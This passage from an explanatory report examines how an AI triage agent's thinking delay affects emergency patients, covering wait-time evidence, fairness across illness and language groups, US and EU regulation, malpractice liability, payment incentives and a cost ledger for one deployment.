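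Better evidence comes from a policy that changed waits for reasons unrelated to how ill each patient was. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours, a share the government later cut to 95%. *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, notes that managers risked losing their jobs over poor results. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and cut mortality by 14%.

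Doctors also admitted more patients and treated them more intensively, which might have saved lives regardless of the wait. In a summary on VoxEU, an economics site, the researchers report that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but not in those whose admissions rose most. They acknowledge that this comparison is not causal, but it still makes the shorter wait the more likely explanation. The 21 minutes is less than the 35 minutes that a careless pause added at the triage desk.

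### Complicated cases and other languages

An agent that decides how long to think will usually take longer over complicated patients, as Claude Opus 5.5 did over hard decisions in the laboratory simulation. In a hospital, these patients include many older people who have several illnesses and take many drugs. A longer pause is fair to them if it improves their care, but not if the answer is no better or if the agent keeps missing the deadline and they get the fallback action instead.

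Scheduling requests to minimize the average wait can make this worse. Suppose two requests reach a server together, one needing 10 seconds and the other 60. If the server takes the short one first, the answers arrive after 10 and 70 seconds, an average of 40. Taking the long one first raises the average to 65. The software will therefore put complicated patients last, and they will wait for other people's answers as well as their own.

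Language can have a similar effect. Developers usually build tokenizers, which split text into tokens, from text that includes a lot of English, so the same sentence often takes more tokens in other languages, especially those with little text online. If a language needs twice as many tokens, the 3,500 tokens of reasoning in the earlier example become 7,000, and 58 seconds become nearly two minutes. A limit set in tokens would cut the reasoning off halfway. A limit set in seconds would give every patient the same maximum wait, but speakers of that language would get the fallback more often.

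The agent could read the patient's own words and reason in English. This would remove most of the delay, because reading longer input adds little time, but a hospital would have to check that the model still understands symptoms correctly. The hospital should record waiting times, errors and fallbacks separately by language, age and number of existing illnesses, because an average over all patients can hide a long wait for a small group.

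### Whom to see first

People disagree about what would make a queue fair. Imagine three patients waiting for one doctor, with invented risks.

| Patient | Risk of death if seen later | Reduction if seen first | Waited so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 1 point | 5 minutes |
| Ben | 10% | 4 points | 20 minutes |
| Chloe | 0.5% | 0.1 points | 3 hours 50 minutes |

A doctor who wants to minimize total harm sees Ben first, because prompt care helps him most. But Chloe may never be seen if people like Ben keep arriving. The fairness of this approach also depends on how the hospital measures harm. If it counts years of life lost instead of deaths, it will tend to put older people behind younger ones.

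Putting the worst-off first means seeing Ana first. Many people feel that the sickest person has the strongest claim, and triage by urgency partly reflects this. But Ana is so ill that seeing her first raises her chance of survival by only one percentage point, while lowering Ben's by four. If an agent divided its thinking time by this rule, it would reason at length about patients whose treatment is already obvious.

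Under a guaranteed maximum wait of four hours, the doctor sees Chloe, who is ten minutes from the limit. The guarantee protects people whom the other rules keep passing over, and patients can understand it and complain when the hospital breaks it. But keeping it means that two much sicker people wait while the doctor sees someone in little danger. RCEM's president, Ian Higginson, complains that emergency doctors face pressure to focus on the least sick patients to improve the headline figures. Hospitals also need enough staff to meet the guarantee. According to GB News' *A&E delays linked to 305 deaths a week*, England's major departments dealt with only 60.5% of patients within four hours in 2025.

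A hospital can avoid most of this conflict over an agent's thinking time by adding computing capacity, which is easier to add than doctors. It can then guarantee every patient an answer or a fallback within, say, 60 seconds, and within that limit give priority to the patients for whom an early answer prevents the most harm. The order in which doctors see patients is harder to choose, and clinicians and patients should help choose it before the software sets it by default.

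### Device rules in the United States

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets the rules. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
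2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms or a single test result.
3. It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion for exempting decision support software from regulation as a medical device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

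Several of the FDA's examples depend on how soon a patient might need care. Software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement, but the FDA focuses its oversight on the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can also avoid enforcement, but not if the pain follows an injury and may need immediate treatment. Software that alerts clinicians to sepsis or stroke is a device, as is software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating. Software that warns about drug interactions can fall outside device regulation.

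The guidance has no example of an agent that assigns triage levels in an emergency department, but such an agent probably fails the fourth criterion because it supports urgent decisions. A maker can't fix this by shortening the pause, since the FDA considers how urgent the clinician's decision is, not how fast the software runs. A longer explanation wouldn't help either, because the clinician would have even less time to check it. For less urgent advice, though, an explanation that takes a minute to write may help a product qualify.

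The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria are part of the statute. A product classified as a device can still be sold, but its maker must meet the FDA's requirements, which can include showing evidence before sale. The hospital is likely to pay for some of that work through the price.

### European rules on triage and defective software

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Makers of such systems will have to meet requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and registration, but none of these sets a maximum response time. The main obligations do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them.

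| System | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, including many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Other high-risk systems in use before the rules apply will fall under them only if their design changes significantly. The 2030 date may apply to some public hospitals.

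A triage agent can fall under both annexes. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat an agent that ranks emergency patients as high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. If the agent is also a medical device, its maker must comply with both the AI Act and device law. Such a maker should plan for the earlier date. The guidelines were still a draft in June, and the rules could change again. In September, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), from TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organizations, warned that a reform of device law might remove medical devices from the AI Act. Testing organizations have a commercial interest in keeping them covered.

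Compensation falls under a different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It expressly covers software and AI, and it also covers psychological harm, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that, since a correction to the original text, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service on or after December 9, 2026.

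A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had until December 9 to pass. When Reed Smith, a law firm, reviewed progress in the summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, and five had made no visible progress. On December 4, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. A hospital or patient therefore has to check the law of the country concerned.

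The directive moves some of the cost of a bad pause to the company that sells the agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this includes companies that sell an agent under their own brand, and that they are liable for injury but not for money the agent loses. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form, so a maker should record when each request arrived, when the answer was sent and which model version produced it.

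It is not yet clear when slowness counts as a defect. An agent that normally answers in 20 seconds but freezes for ten minutes after a faulty update looks defective. Januschewsky notes that a bad update can trigger liability while the maker still controls the software. An agent that takes 60 seconds, as its manual specifies, probably isn't defective for that reason alone. If the hospital placed it at a busy desk where the 60-second wait caused a long line, the hospital made the mistake.

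Claims against the hospital still depend mainly on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring such claims, but later withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Stanciuc reported in October that lawmakers disagree about reviving the directive, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

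### Suing over a delay

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor or hospital for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and thereby caused an injury, so a delay alone is not enough. A doctor who waits for an agent's answer while a patient visibly gets worse may fall below the standard, and blaming the software may not be a strong defense. A hospital's written deadline may become evidence against it if the system often missed the deadline and nobody acted.

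Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. Suppose prompt treatment would have given a patient a 40% chance of survival, a delay cut it to 30%, and the patient died. Under the traditional rule, the family must show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have saved the patient. A 40% chance is too low to show that, so they get nothing. Some American states instead allow a claim for the lost chance, which here might bring 10% of full compensation.

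A short pause is almost impossible to sue over under either rule. By the earlier estimate, a one-minute delay adds about 3 deaths to the roughly 2,600 that would occur anyway among 10,000 patients with septic shock. Each family could show only a roughly 1 in 870 chance that the delay caused the death. Patients further back in the triage line have even weaker cases, because they would have to show that the agent's pause over another patient caused their injuries.

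Fear of lawsuits gives a hospital good reason to prevent a ten-minute freeze but little reason to shorten a pause from 60 seconds to 30. Shortening the pause might save more lives than preventing the freeze if it affects every patient, but nobody could identify the patients it saved. Someone has to look for the harm from the longer pause in the whole department's records, because no individual claim will reveal it.

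### What payers reward

Payment rules can penalize delays that courts ignore, but the penalty is often the wrong size. Medicare's sepsis measure, SEP-1, gives a hospital credit for a patient only if staff complete every required step on time, including antibiotics within three hours for severe sepsis. Medicare adopted the measure for a program that adjusts hospital payments, starting with fiscal year 2026.

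The measure gives staff a strong reason to hurry near the three-hour cutoff but only a weak one before it. If an agent's two-minute pause moves the antibiotics from 2 hours 59 minutes to 3 hours 1 minute, the hospital loses credit for that patient, although by Liu's estimate for severe sepsis a delay that short causes only about one extra death per 7,500 patients. If a delay moves the antibiotics from 30 minutes to two and a half hours, the hospital keeps its credit, even though by the same estimate the delay causes about one extra death per 125 patients.

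The cutoff can also encourage unnecessary treatment. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has sepsis may give antibiotics just to protect the score. Like the guideline's time windows, the measure doesn't count delays before anyone suspects sepsis. Payers could reduce these problems by also tracking the time from arrival and giving partial credit for each hour saved.

Outside such measures, the effect of delay on a hospital's finances depends on how the hospital is paid. If an insurer pays a fixed amount for each diagnosis, the hospital bears the extra cost of a patient who gets worse while waiting. If the insurer pays for each service, it bears much of that cost, and the patient may pay some through fees and premiums. A hospital can also lose income when patients leave before treatment. UVA Darden's *Quick Fixes* reports that almost 2% of American emergency patients do so because of long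 waits.

Woodworth and Holmes (2020), in *Just a Minute*, estimate that ten more minutes of waiting raises a hospital's cost of caring for a patient with a serious condition by 6%. Tradeoffs' *The cost of long ED wait times* (2020) reports that the increase was 3% for moderately ill patients. The method relies on similar patients getting different triage levels depending on which nurse they happen to see, which Tradeoffs compares to a coin flip. It works only if the nurse affects costs through the wait alone. A lower triage level may also lead doctors to order fewer tests at first, which would distort the estimate.

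Computing costs far less than the delay. If a model costs $20 per million output tokens, 30 seconds of thinking at 60 tokens a second produces 1,800 tokens and costs less than 4 cents. If a nurse who costs the hospital $60 an hour waits for the answer, those 30 seconds cost another 50 cents. For a seriously ill patient whose care would otherwise cost $5,000, a 6% increase adds $300. A hospital that chooses a slower model to save a few cents on tokens could easily lose money.

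Larger delays elsewhere matter more. A study summarized in JUCM, an urgent care journal, found that boarding an acute stroke patient in the emergency department cost $1,856 a day, compared with $993 on a ward. Moving that patient to a ward a day sooner would save $863, enough to pay for 30 seconds of AI thinking for each of about 24,000 people at the assumed price.

### A ledger for one deployment

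This ledger covers the department with one triage desk, ten arrivals an hour and an agent that thinks for 30 seconds while the nurse waits. The dollar amounts are based on the assumptions above.

| Cost | Size | Who bears it | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later treatment for the patient being assessed | 30 seconds | That patient | The hospital, by setting the limit and starting safe treatment during the pause |
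| Longer line for triage | About 35 minutes per patient | Everyone waiting | The hospital, by running the thinking during vital signs or opening a second desk |
| Longer pauses and more fallbacks for some groups | Unknown until measured | Patients with complicated illnesses or whose language needs more tokens | The maker, by testing each language, and the hospital, by checking results for each group |
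| Nurse's idle time | 50 cents per patient | The hospital | The hospital, by giving the nurse useful work during the pause |
| Computing | Under 4 cents per patient | The hospital, directly or through the maker's price | The hospital, by choosing a lower effort setting where tests support it |
| Extra care for patients who get worse | About 6% per ten minutes for serious cases | The hospital or the health insurer, depending on the contract | The hospital, by shortening the line |
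| Missed payment targets | Depends on the payer | The hospital | The payer, by replacing all-or-nothing cutoffs with partial credit |
| Interruptions and blame | Varies by shift | Nurses and doctors | The hospital, by limiting requests and stating who is responsible for the pause |
| Regulatory compliance | Depends on the country and the product | The maker, then its customers | The maker, by planning for device rules from the start |
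| Compensation for proven injury | Rare but large | The hospital, clinician or maker, and their liability insurers | The hospital, with a tested fallback, and the maker, with reliable updates |
| Injury too small to prove in any one case | A few deaths among thousands of patients | Patients and their families | The hospital, by comparing waits and deaths across all its patients, and regulators, by requiring it to publish them |
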